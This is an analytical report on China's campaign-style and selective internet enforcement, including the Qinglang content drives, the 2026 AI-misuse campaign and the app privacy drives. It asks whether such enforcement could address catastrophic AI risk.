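# Campaign-style and selective enforcement in Chinese internet regulation, and whether it would reach catastrophic AI risk

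## How campaign-style enforcement works in China

Chinese regulators police much of the internet in bursts. A central office announces a campaign against a named problem, local officials and companies spend weeks or months removing whatever fits the description, the authorities publish totals, and enforcement eases until the next campaign. AI has been among the targets since 2025. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, data and generative AI, acted against more than 14,000 AI products (websites, apps and software agents) in about ten weeks. It also removed more than six million items of content and took down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which carries the CAC's own account.

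It is unclear whether a state that can do this in ten weeks would use the same power against catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm from AI, chiefly through biological, chemical or cyber attack or through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. These worries mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, covers such risks in a non-binding framework. They are awkward for an internet regulator to handle because they can be hard to detect. Anyone can see and report a fake video of a flood, but a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen may be discovered only when a competent person tests for it.

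Campaign-style enforcement alternates long periods of weak enforcement with short, centrally ordered periods of intense enforcement. According to *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), a chapter in a handbook of comparative law, the lax periods have few inspections and weak sanctions, and regulated firms strongly influence enforcement. In the coercive periods, inspections multiply, sanctions toughen, central authorities monitor their local agents, and the firms lose influence. Political leaders control the process and pick salient targets, sometimes just after a scandal. The chapter finds similar campaigns in Western law enforcement, though the style fits well with an authoritarian and increasingly fragmented state.

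Lax enforcement may matter more than crackdowns for a danger that builds up slowly inside a few companies, but it is easy to study only the crackdowns because they produce the announcements.

### One special action, step by step

A single drive is officially called a special action (专项行动) and has a stated theme, a list of targets and a time limit. The CAC has run a series of them on online content since 2016 under the name Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). The 2026 drive against AI misuse is part of that series.

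On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced the start of a four-month campaign. Its targets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), included AI-made disinformation, violations of minors' rights, distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade "digital swill". Officials would also check whether large models were registered and what safety review they had in place.

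The notices behind such announcements follow a set form. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) gives a complete example in English, from April 2022, on the algorithms of internet services. It is addressed to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees. It sets an end date of early December 2022 and lists five tasks: companies inspect and correct themselves; joint teams under the CAC visit some of them; companies file their algorithms; they appoint staff responsible for algorithm security; and they fix whatever the inspectors find within a deadline. The final section tells officials to increase their "ideological awareness" and forbids leaks, favours to relatives and friends, and covert manipulation. The notice sets no numerical quota and no test for whether the problem has been solved.

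Target lists can be very loose. David Bandurski of the China Media Project examined a two-month CAC drive against "self-media", the accounts run by ordinary members of the public. The drive began in the same month as a scandal over an influencer who had faked a story about a schoolchild's homework book lost in Paris. The drive's five targets included "self-directed fakery" and inventing personas that offend public morals. Lists like this give companies good reason to remove more than they strictly cover. Bandurski regards the Qinglang series as a symptom of movement-style governance, in which superiors push their agendas down through the system and applying rules carefully comes second.

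Provincial offices turn the central order into local plans, which differed considerably in 2026. According to Xinhua, Beijing combined platform self-checks with regular patrols, technical screening and checks of tips. The office in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, examined the models themselves more closely, looking at their ability to review content, the safety of their training data and "data poisoning" (planting corrupt material for models to absorb). It then ordered fixes that included frequent regression tests, which check whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. Guangdong brought several departments together and used automated patrols, human review, site visits and talks with companies.

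Companies do most of the work. During the first phase, Huawei began checking whether AI services in its app store had registered and labelled their output. The developer Zhipu built a model to review conversations in which a user's intent reverses over several turns. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection. These descriptions come from the regulator and include no error rates or before-and-after measurements. Some of the work may already have been under way before the campaign.

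From June, the public could also report violations to the CAC through a special channel with a hotline and a website. The notice, which appears in GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026), lists fourteen categories of complaint, from unregistered models to fake accounts that AI runs on someone's behalf. Such a channel costs little to run and gives Beijing information that has not passed through local officials.

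When officials find a violation, they often begin with a regulatory talk (约谈), in which they summon a company's managers, warn them and demand changes. Rectification (整改) is an order to correct the violation by a deadline, usually before or instead of a fine. In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng AI, had not properly labelled AI-made content. The CAC directed its local office to hold talks, demand corrections and issue warnings, according to GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). The CAC's summary of the second phase of its campaign against AI misuse, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure for services that refused to make corrections.

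National figures for all internet enforcement show that a talk seldom leads to a fine. In 2025 the cyberspace authorities summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521, or about one fine for every eleven talks, according to Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). They also shut 9,637 sites and apps, many of which may have been plainly illegal operations that officials would see no point in summoning. For 2024, Xinhua's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025) reported 11,159 talks and 4,046 warnings or fines. By these figures, both fell by almost half in a year, though a change in how officials count could explain some of the drop.

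The last step of a campaign is publishing totals. The Chinese verb behind "acted against" (处置) covers anything from an ordered correction to a takedown, so the figure of 14,000 AI products for 2026 is not a count of removals. Nobody outside the system knows how many offending products existed, so outsiders can't work out what share of them the campaign reached. They also don't know how many of the products acted against were harmless or came back under another name.

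### Who does the enforcing

The CAC is one organisation with two names. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to the Party's propaganda system and explains how its two identities are related. It makes rules, grants licences and imposes penalties under its state name, and is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, under its Party name. Official lists have placed the CAC directly under the Party's Central Committee since 2018. Its powers initially covered online content, but the 2016 Cybersecurity Law and two 2021 laws on data security and personal information extended them to almost any business with online operations.

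Party rank gives the CAC more political weight than an ordinary ministry, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) points out. It also makes the CAC opaque. At the time of the DigiChina study, the CAC published no organisational structure, annual budget or annual report on information disclosure, all of which Chinese administrative agencies normally release. Outsiders usually have to infer why it chose one target over another from the choice itself.

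Enforcement works very differently below the central level. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) draws on three months of fieldwork in the summer of 2022 inside a county-level cyberspace office in a prosperous eastern city, with 42 interviews of current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees for a district of more than half a million people, and its superiors expected it to watch more than 60 platforms. It had no authority to make a platform remove anything. Staff used their own phones to press the same "Report" button as any other user. The platforms did not know who they were and began to discount their complaints as abuse of the function.

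To get around this, the office bought monitoring software from a private company and borrowed young civil servants from other departments. Eventually about a hundred people were in a WeChat group called the "Cavalry Team". When someone posted a link, they all reported it within minutes. One weekly summary shows 301 posts reported and 286 removed. Much of this effort targeted trivial posts, such as jokes about the new mayor's clothes and videos of teenagers smoking at school.

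Each local cyberspace office answers to both the cyberspace office above it and the Party committee at its own level. The higher office gives occasional professional guidance, while the Party committee decides budgets, staffing, promotions and punishments. Zhang and colleagues call the result a classic principal-agent problem, in which the agent (the local office) pursues aims that the principal (Beijing) does not share.

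One county office is weak evidence about a whole country, and the study cautions that offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou may work differently. Most leading AI developers are based in those cities, and central and provincial offices do have direct leverage over large platforms. Still, the study rules out the idea that thousands of local offices stand ready to inspect whatever Beijing names. Most of these officials trained in the humanities, arts or social sciences. They can count posts, but someone else would have to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities.

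Other agencies hold powers that the CAC lacks or shares. The police can detain people, and the Ministry of Public Security took part in the 2026 AI drive, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises telecoms and apps, with a communications administration in each province. Their work overlaps considerably. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) records MIIT, the police, a national computer-virus centre and the Beijing and Shanghai communications administrations each naming or delisting apps in a single monthly round-up. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition and consumer authority, has a smaller part in AI rules. The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly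 issued labelling rules for AI content in March 2025, while the market regulator contributed to the accompanying technical standard, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

Platforms are the first line of enforcement. *Meatspace*, by Batke and Edelson, describes a system in which Beijing, aware of its own limits, outsources censorship to private companies. Rules from 2020 require platforms to inspect content in real time and keep illegal material off their services, and the government can suspend or close a platform that fails to do so. The state therefore needs few content inspectors. The arrangement works because platforms can recognise what the state wants removed and lose little by deleting it. A developer that found a dangerous capability in its best model could lose much more, because it might have to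 withdraw the product itself.

Between campaigns, the state controls AI companies mainly through filing (备案). Public generative AI services must register and undergo a security assessment before they launch in China. This requirement grew out of earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Those rules require filing from services that can sway public opinion or mobilise society, as *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains.

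### Why campaigns recur

China often launches repeated campaigns against the same problems instead of building steady enforcement. Three explanations are that inspectors are scarce, that the central government has incomplete information about its local agents, and that visible crackdowns have political value.

*Campaign-style law enforcement in China* (Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews the evidence on campaigns against organised crime and offers bottom-up and top-down explanations for them. The bottom-up explanation is that campaigns make up for the failure of routine policing and break up collusion between local officials and gangsters. The top-down explanation is that political elites stir up moral panics and have long favoured heavy penalties. Internet regulation doesn't involve gangsters in the usual sense, so the argument applies only by analogy, though parts of it apply well.

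Staff shortage is the easiest part to confirm. An office of seven people cannot steadily enforce rules on 60 platforms, but it can borrow a hundred people for a while when local leaders care about the problem. A national campaign works the way the Cavalry Team did in one district, by concentrating scarce attention on one problem while other work waits.

Local officials know more than Beijing about local firms and have reasons to withhold some of what they know. Joint inspection teams and public hotlines let the central government gather information without relying on them. The best quantitative evidence comes from pollution control. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* uses confidential government data on individual firms to study central environmental inspections. Before the inspections, firms with more economic influence broke more environmental standards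 and received fewer penalties than other firms. Once the inspections became a regular institution, these differences narrowed significantly, and they stayed narrower between inspections. However, inspectors can measure pollution from outside a factory, and central inspectors of AI developers would need an equivalent measurement.

Campaigns also send political messages. *Politics of Crime Control* (Wang 2020) argues that the drive against organised crime strengthened the party-state by easing a crisis of legitimacy, which Wang links partly to the economic slowdown. For online campaigns, the message comes from the top leadership. Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the leadership had treated online governance as important and had contained "online chaos" (网络乱象), according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The title of the 2026 AI drive also uses the word for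 "chaos" (乱象). Officials who compete with their peers for promotion have a strong incentive to respond with large enforcement figures.

These explanations lead to similar conclusions about most past campaigns but different predictions for frontier AI. If campaigns exist to make up for failures of routine enforcement, a serious gap in the oversight of AI developers could prompt one before any disaster. If they exist mainly for public display, a campaign against catastrophic risk would probably have to wait for an accident or a scandal, because until then there would be little to show the public. Wang and Wang also describe the method's drawbacks in criminal justice, including procedural injustice and swings between severity and neglect. Such swings would be a poor safeguard against catastrophic AI risk, because a single catastrophe during a period of neglect would be enough to cause the harm.

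### Selectivity between harms and between firms

No regulator enforces every rule against everyone. Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some violators or harms and not to others, which is easy when the rule is vague. Batke and Edelson compare Chinese online censorship to American speed limits, which most drivers exceed a little. Few drivers get a ticket, and the officer has wide discretion over whom to stop.

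Campaigns are also selective about which harms they target. None of the fourteen categories in the 2026 reporting channel specifically covers biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. The nearest are the use of AI for illegal activities, poor security management of open-source models, and weak safety and filtering on AI platforms. An official who wanted to pursue a dangerous model could probably use one of these categories, and MiniMax's blocking of malware shows that some cyber misuse already counts. But the categories would allow such action without requiring it. Political security, which in official usage means the security of Communist Party rule and the political system, has had the regulator's attention for much longer, as have pornography and gambling.

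Selectivity between firms is clearest in forbearance, a regulator's deliberate choice not to use a power it has against a violator it could reach. The likely beneficiary is a strategically favoured firm, a company whose success the state treats as a national economic or security goal. The pollution study shows that influence can win a firm leniency in China. The evidence from internet regulation is more mixed. Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the CAC took action against ByteDance's news app Toutiao and Alibaba's UCWeb, so size and national importance do not put a company out of reach. But enforcement can also work in companies' favour. A two-month Qinglang drive in 2026, announced in a notice translated in Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026),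 required platforms to remove malicious posts about businesses, including negative stories timed to share listings and product launches.

The CAC has tried to narrow its officials' discretion. Rules in force since August 2025 tie fines to set ranges and require officials to give reasons for a penalty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Application of the Administrative Penalty Discretion Benchmarks* (2025). Such rules govern the size of a penalty once a case exists, but officials who hold back mostly do so earlier, by not opening a case, which leaves little trace. A developer with a clean record may have complied, escaped notice or been protected. Telling these apart requires cases in which the regulator knew of a violation, had the power to punish it and held back, ideally while a less favoured firm was punished for the same conduct.

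## The Qinglang content campaigns since 2016

The Qinglang campaigns are the clearest record of which harms the CAC chooses to pursue, because the CAC announces its targets in advance. Qinglang began as a single campaign in 2016 and is now a yearly programme of about a dozen drives, some of which recur at the same time each year.

### From one campaign to a yearly programme

The 2016 campaign mostly went after material that was already illegal. Shijie Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, lists child pornography, fraud and gore among its main targets. Parts of it covered children's apps, cloud storage and directory sites people used to find other websites. By late November the authorities had closed about a million accounts and 1.3 million groups and personal pages, and had arrested more than 17,000 suspects.

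In 2019 the CAC ran a similar six-month drive under a different title, and Hebei province borrowed the Qinglang name for its own campaign. The CAC next used the name nationally in May 2020, for an eight-month campaign against pornography, vulgarity, online abuse, malicious marketing and invasions of privacy. The public was arguing at the time about whether children should work as livestreamers, after a boy in the north-east became famous for imitating his teacher. In July the CAC added a drive to protect minors during the summer holidays.

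The campaigns took their present form in 2021, when officials presented eight drives for the year at a press conference. Ahead of the Party's centenary, one drive targeted "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that contradict the Party's own. Another targeted celebrity rankings and fan clubs, in a year of scandals in the entertainment industry. By the end of August, the CAC had ordered platforms to abolish celebrity rankings. The social network Weibo had also suspended the account of the actor Zhao Liying's studio for 15 days after her fan groups fought with others.

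The annual plans for 2021 to 2025 list 45 drives, but the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen (2026), says more than 60 were carried out in those years in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*. Some of the difference may come from how officials count. For example, the four-month drive on minors that began in July 2026 has two stages, each with its own Qinglang title, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026). The CAC also adds drives during the year. It planned ten in 2022 and reported carrying out 13. A harm left out of the annual plan can therefore still become the target of a campaign a few months later.

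### Which harms the drives target

The table below sorts 50 drives by type of harm to check whether content and political security dominate the series. It covers the 45 drives in the annual plans and five that the CAC announced individually in 2026. Each drive counts once, under the harm in its title. If the title gives only a season or a type of service, the drive goes under the main harm in its published description. Drives aimed at algorithms, apps or AI all count as technical, even when officials were mainly worried about what those systems showed to users.

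| Harm | Drives | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mood and morals | Spring Festival (2021–2026); "self-media" accounts (2023–2025); livestreaming (2022, 2024); short videos (2023); entertainment rankings and fan clubs (2021); rumours (2022); online abuse (2023); lifestyle platforms (2023); misuse of language (2024); local information pages (2024); negative emotions (2025) | 19 | 38% |
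| Commercial abuse | Paid posters and fake traffic (2021–2023); attacks on companies' reputations (2023–2026); influencer agencies (2022); short-video marketing (2025); livestream tipping (2025) | 10 | 20% |
| Minors | Children's online environment (2021–2026) | 6 | 12% |
| Technical security | Algorithms (2021, 2022); app services (2022); labelling of AI content (2024); AI misuse (2025, 2026) | 6 | 12% |
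| Political content | Historical nihilism (2021); push notifications (2021); "order" in online communication (2022, 2023); unlicensed news services (2024) | 5 | 10% |
| Fraud | Account registration and names (2021, 2022, 2026); links to gambling and pornography (2024) | 4 | 8% |

The campaigns focused mainly on content. Even most of the technical drives were largely about content, such as unlabelled synthetic images or how algorithms distributed news. The 2022 algorithm drive came closest to inspecting the systems themselves. None of the 50 titles mentions cyberattacks, biological or chemical harm, or loss of control.

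The claim about political security is weaker. Only five drives were openly political. *Crackdown launched on illegal online news services* (Jiang, 2024) reports that one of them, a three-month campaign against illegal news services in 2024, aimed to strengthen "mainstream" opinion as well as remove false stories. Political content and public mood together make up 48% of the drives, but that share depends on debatable choices about how to classify the drives. It falls to 38% without the five drives on rumours, online abuse and self-media, which a government with no interest in controlling opinion might also run. It rises to 58% if the drives that shield companies from criticism and the 2021 algorithm drive on news count as political. A few titles, such as the one on lifestyle platforms, give too little detail to classify with confidence.

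The drives of 2026 covered a similar range. The Spring Festival campaign in February targeted "marriage fears", "childbearing anxiety", rumours about holiday travel and mass-produced AI junk, according to Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. In June the CAC began three months of checks on account names for people posing as officials, journalists, doctors or soldiers. Other drives dealt with AI misuse, minors and malicious posts about companies.

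Twelve of the 50 drives were the annual Spring Festival and minors campaigns, which run whether or not there has been a scandal. AI has also been in the plan every year since 2024, and China Daily (2025) describes its misuse as a central focus of the 2025 programme. So a subject can become a regular target without a new crisis each time, though all the regular targets so far are harms that the public already sees.

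Campaign titles are only a rough guide to how much work the authorities put into fighting each harm, because some harms fall mainly to other programmes. The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry run a separate annual campaign on illegal collection of personal data (Jiang, 2026, *Govt trains its guns on illegal data collection*), so Qinglang titles understate their interest in technical problems. The titles also understate the effort against fraud. Prosecutors charged 77,000 people with crimes committed over the internet in the first half of 2026 (China Daily, 2026, *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance*). Political censorship also continues all year without a campaign.

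### The 2025 drive against negative emotions

On 22 September 2025 the CAC began a two-month drive against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions" on social media, short-video and livestreaming platforms. Officials were to check trending topics, rankings, recommendations and comments. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) sets out four targets:

- stirring up extreme hostility between groups, including feuds between fan clubs;
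- spreading panic and anxiety, through invented emergencies or by "selling" anxiety about jobs and education;
- encouraging online abuse and violence, through staged fights, gore, violent AI images or dangerous stunts;
- excessive pessimism, such as claims that effort is useless or one-sided attention to negative cases.

A moderator can apply parts of this list fairly consistently, because gore is visible and whether an emergency happened is a matter of fact. The rules on anxiety and pessimism have no such test. A graduate's post about failing to find work may be true and may also make other graduates anxious. The word "malicious" seems to limit the drive to people with bad intentions, but a moderator sees only the post. David Bandurski of the China Media Project asked how anyone would tell ordinary negativity from incitement, and the published targets give no way to do so.

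According to Shijie Wang, platforms responded to the vagueness by limiting the reach of posts indiscriminately or deleting them. On the first day, Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers across the major platforms, lost all his accounts. He had often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find jobs. Hu Chenfeng, a commentator with more than ten million followers, disappeared from every platform the same day. He had contrasted poorer, nationalist users of Chinese Android phones with more liberal city-dwellers who use iPhones. The authorities gave no reason for either ban. Zhang's accounts came back a month later, also without explanation, and in his first livestream he told viewers that every university major had great potential.

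These cases show that the drive reached speech about real social problems, but they are weaker evidence that platforms remove too much on their own initiative. Each man was banned from several competing platforms at once, so officials may have ordered the bans. Wang and Bandurski argue mainly from incentives. Neither offers a sample of deleted posts from before and during the drive, which would be needed to measure over-removal against the published targets.

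Three CAC penalties against platforms that September show how strong those incentives are. The first, on 11 September, was against Xiaohongshu, the social network known abroad as RedNote. Bird & Bird, which does not name the companies, reports that two platforms had let celebrity gossip crowd their trending lists and the third had filled its list with sensational crime stories from unofficial sources. In each case the CAC summoned the company, ordered corrections by a deadline and demanded strict treatment of the staff responsible. Two of the penalties came before the drive began and so were not part of it, but every platform would have learned from them what the CAC was watching.

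The account mentions no fines. A correction order does little harm to a large company, but the manager who runs the trending list has more to fear. None of the three platforms was penalized for deleting too much. When platforms are penalized only for deleting too little, a moderator who is unsure about a post has good reason to remove it.

AI developers might respond to a vague safety rule in much the same way. They could make a model refuse more requests, which is fairly easy to do and to show to an inspector, without finding out whether the model has a dangerous capability or whether a determined user could still use it.

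### False military stories in 2026

The CAC's treatment of AI-made stories about the armed forces shows how a broader campaign can also serve political security. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the CAC announced penalties for several accounts that had used AI to invent or distort military subjects. One account had made up a pregnant woman whose husband had died on a military mission, and asked viewers to like and share her story. Another had posted AI videos of people in uniform, including one who aimed a gun at the camera and threatened to shoot. Others had mocked public figures connected with the military.

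The invented widow was a familiar trick for gaining followers. The CAC said that the posts had misled the public and had also damaged the military's image, a complaint that would apply even to satire that deceived nobody. Jiang's report shows that the CAC thought military stories important enough for a separate announcement. It can't show that the CAC treated them more harshly than similar lies about civilians, because it gives no total for the accounts penalised and doesn't compare the two groups.

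The offending material was also easy to find, because a moderator can see a uniform in a video without any technical knowledge of the AI system that produced it. The CAC could punish this misuse of AI without examining a model.

### Why online content suits this kind of enforcement

Campaigns depend on online posts being public, countable and removable. Because posts are public, users and officials can find violations without entering a company's offices. Local offices can count them to report progress to their superiors. Removal takes effect at once, costs the platform little, and can usually be reversed if it was a mistake, as when Zhang Xuefeng got his accounts back. By contrast, taking down an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded would not retrieve their copies.

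AI also helps with enforcement. Zhuang wants regulators to use new technology to detect hidden violations and enforce rules more precisely. A CSET note on Xi Jinping's November 2025 speech about online governance concludes that Xi appears to think AI helps the Party's control of the internet more than it threatens it. This gives the leadership a reason unrelated to model safety to improve content enforcement.

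Even violations in online content can be hard to detect. The 2024 campaign on language targeted deliberate misspellings and homophones, which people use to evade filters. Zhuang acknowledges that online violations have become better hidden and harder for officials to discover, trace, prove and punish. He also writes that old problems return in new forms, especially when someone profits from them.

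Zhuang describes a shift from managing mainly content to managing content, behaviour and the people or organisations behind them. He says regulation now covers data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He lists technology getting out of control among the risks, but his examples are deepfakes, false information, poisoned training data, criminal use of agents, and algorithms that encourage addiction or bias. Most of these eventually have effects that a user, victim or platform can notice, unlike a hidden ability to help with a biological attack.

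### Protection and ideological control

The official case for Qinglang is that people want a safer internet and the market does not provide one. Zhuang calls a healthy online environment a public good and argues that some accounts will do almost anything for traffic. The 2026 drive to protect minors gives this argument a good deal of support, because its targets include things many governments would want to stop, such as people posing as new friends to get private photographs from children, videos promoting choking challenges, coded advertisements for e-cigarettes, and AI characters that produce sexual material.

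There is some evidence of public demand. Chinese internet users filed 22.1 million reports of illegal or harmful material in January 2026, almost a third more than a year earlier, according to GMT8 Press' *In January of this year, a total of 22.146 million cases* (2026). About 95% of the reports went to platforms and the rest to the CAC and its local offices. The examples given are pornography, gambling, infringement and rumours. But one post can attract many reports, and local officials file some of them, such as those in the county office's "Cavalry Team". It is also hard to tell from the figure whether the public wants the state to remove pessimism.

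Critics see the protective aims as cover for ideological control. Bandurski argues that the campaigns are meant to create fear, so that people who don't know where the limits are censor themselves and platforms delete content faster to be safe. Shijie Wang argues that the 2025 drive turned unemployment, conflict between men and women, and social pressure into national security issues, which let officials treat complaints about these problems as malicious or as the result of Western influence.

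The International Campaign for Tibet's *China launches three-month crackdown on the internet* (2026) accepts that Qinglang tackles real fraud and misinformation, but argues that the drives also tighten control over what people can say. The advocacy group describes warnings, reduced visibility and bans for people who livestream or comment in Tibetan. Its evidence mostly concerns restrictions that existed before the June 2026 drive on account names, and its claim that this drive would make them worse is a prediction.

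The account-names drive shows how closely the two purposes are linked. The notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *Starting today, we will carry out a special three-month campaign* (2026), forbids unqualified people from calling themselves health consultants or legal advisers, and targets accounts that use words such as "news" or "report" to look like established media. The first rule protects patients and clients. The second may protect readers from impostors, but it also limits who can present themselves as a source of news.

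Officials state the political purpose openly. Zhuang repeats Xi's warning that a Party unable to master the internet will be unable to stay in power for long. The disagreement is about whether protection is also a serious aim, and the themes suggest that it is. Drives on minors, fraud and commercial abuse make up 40% of the total, though some of the commercial ones protect companies from criticism. The critics have a stronger case about method, because the same officials, platforms and filters serve both purposes, and vague wording lets a drive move from one to the other without a new rule.

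Bandurski also argues that the need for repeated special actions shows that the method is ineffective. This goes a little too far, since a problem can return every year and still be smaller than it would have been without enforcement. Police forces repeat campaigns against drunk driving for the same reason. But Zhuang himself has said that problems return, so it is hard to claim that the drives have solved them.

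### What the published totals can show

By Zhuang's count, the Qinglang drives removed 828 million items of content between 2021 and 2025, more than 450,000 a day, and led to action against 170 million accounts. These figures are good evidence that the CAC can get platforms to delete material on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence about harm.

Zhuang does not divide the totals by theme. A fraudulent advertisement, a cruel comment about a child and a graduate's complaint about the job market each count as one item. So sorting the drives by title, however accurately, can't show what share of the deletions was political. One drive against unlicensed news might have removed more posts than several drives on minors, or far fewer.

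Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In 2022 the CAC reported removing 54.3 million items in 13 drives. That was about a fifth of the drives over the five years but less than 7% of the items, so the other years must have had far higher totals on average. Platforms may have become better at finding violations, or AI may have produced more junk for them to find. Officials may also have widened the definition or started counting automatic deletions.

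Totals for a single drive can be just as puzzling. In early July, CRI's *위법·불량 정보 600만 건 이상 정리… 중앙인터넷정보판공실, AI 응용 혼란 정비* (2026) reported more than six million removals in the 2026 drive on AI misuse. Two months later, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported 5.61 million. A running total should not fall, so the two numbers probably cover different phases.

Action against an account can also range from mild to severe, but the total counts every case equally. In August 2026 the CAC announced action against more than 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreams, where several performers appear together and compete for viewers' gifts. According to Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator penalizes over 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreaming* (2026), the penalties ranged from limits on comments to a permanent ban on livestreaming, and one account was closed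 after minors had taken part.

These totals don't measure whether fewer people lost money to scams. Mistakes can make a campaign look more successful, because the total goes up when platforms delete more harmless posts to be safe.

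## The app privacy drives since 2019 and whether compliance lasts

Qinglang mostly targets material that anyone can see. Since 2019 Chinese regulators have also run campaigns against mobile apps that collect personal data without consent or without needing it. Users rarely notice this collection, so an inspector has to install the app, watch what data it reads and sends, and compare that with its privacy policy. Software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components from other companies that handle functions such as maps or advertising, collect much of the data. A campaign that had to test AI models would face similar difficulties.

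### How the drives run

MIIT launched the first drive in October 2019 with the CAC and two other agencies, and followed it with more in August 2020, July 2021 and February 2023. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A central notice lists the violations. The 2019 notice had eight types, and the 2020 notice added problems such as personalised advertising and brought in SDK makers.
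2. Every month or two, government agencies choose a set of apps from the main app stores, usually popular ones. They test the apps themselves or hire private testing firms.
3. The agencies publish a list of violators and send technical reports to the app stores, which pass them on to the companies.
4. Each company has a short time, typically five working days, to submit a corrected version.
5. The agencies test the new version. If it fails, they tell the stores to remove the app.

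The stores must also review new apps before listing them. By June 2022 MIIT had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000, or about one in a thousand. The process is faster than in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission takes an average of 294 days to complete an investigation under the children's privacy law. Some of that speed comes from leaving out safeguards, and Jing and colleagues suggest giving companies more protection against incorrect findings.

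The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry opened the 2026 drive on 2 April. Their notice, translated in Sabio's *Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2026), sets out seven special actions covering apps and SDKs, online advertising, education, transport, healthcare, finance, and crimes such as insiders selling personal data. The agencies promise strict penalties for serious violators who refuse to make corrections. Deadlines vary between agencies; when the CAC named 30 apps in June, it gave their operators 15 working days, according to 华侨网's *中央网信办通报30款App个人信息收集使用问题* (2026). Fourteen of the 30 had no effective way to delete an account.

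By mid-August the authorities had reviewed more than 20,000 apps and SDKs, ordered corrections to more than 4,000 and publicly named more than 1,100, according to MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* (2026). They had penalised more than 400, in some cases by removing them from app stores, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). So inspectors ordered corrections to about one in five of the products they reviewed, and about one in ten of those led to a penalty. Inspectors favour popular apps and priority sectors, so the rate across the whole market may differ from one in five.

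Fines for data violations vary widely. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, describes a 10 million yuan fine (about $1.5 million) in Shanghai for a large travel platform that had sent personal data abroad beyond what the CAC had approved. In Zhejiang, a company paid 50,000 yuan after hackers exploited a weak password and stole data. Neither case was about an app collecting too much data, for which the main threats are public naming and removal.

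### What engineers reported

In autumn 2023 Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on compliance during the drives, following a prepared set of topics but leaving room for follow-up questions. They recruited 15 mainly through WeChat groups about app privacy and the other three through referrals. The engineers worked in ten cities for companies with 20 to 200,000 employees. The researchers stopped at 18 because the last interviews had produced no new themes.

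Six engineers felt the drives had reduced the number of invasive apps. One had earlier helped build a flashlight app that accessed users' calendars and signed them up for charges they had not authorised. Another recalled that apps of every kind used to collect as much data as they could to profile their users, but that this had become less common. Two said many SDK makers had themselves begun trying to comply after government agencies started testing SDKs directly.

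These are impressions from people whose job is compliance, and the study did not measure what data any app collected. The engineers criticised app stores, testing firms and their own employers, but none directly criticised the central government, which Jing and colleagues think may reflect self-censorship. Ant Group, whose Alipay platform hosts some of the products that regulators test, helped fund the research.

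Eight of the engineers had received conflicting reports on the same app from different stores, which use different tools and update them at different times. One said that stores often outsource reviews to more than ten companies. One store found that an app collected extra data on one model of Huawei phone, but the developers could not reproduce the problem on their own devices. Standards also changed quickly. One engineer said that the rules changed within a month to count Bluetooth information as personal data. Some employers cut the pay or bonuses of engineers whose code failed a review.

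The testing tools also covered some kinds of personal data much better than others. According to one engineer, app stores mostly look for data that identifies a device, such as its serial number, because apps can get it only through a fixed set of system functions. The tools barely cover phone numbers or family details, which the engineer considered far more sensitive, because each app handles them in its own way. A company could therefore pass by fixing what the tools detect while continuing to misuse more sensitive data.

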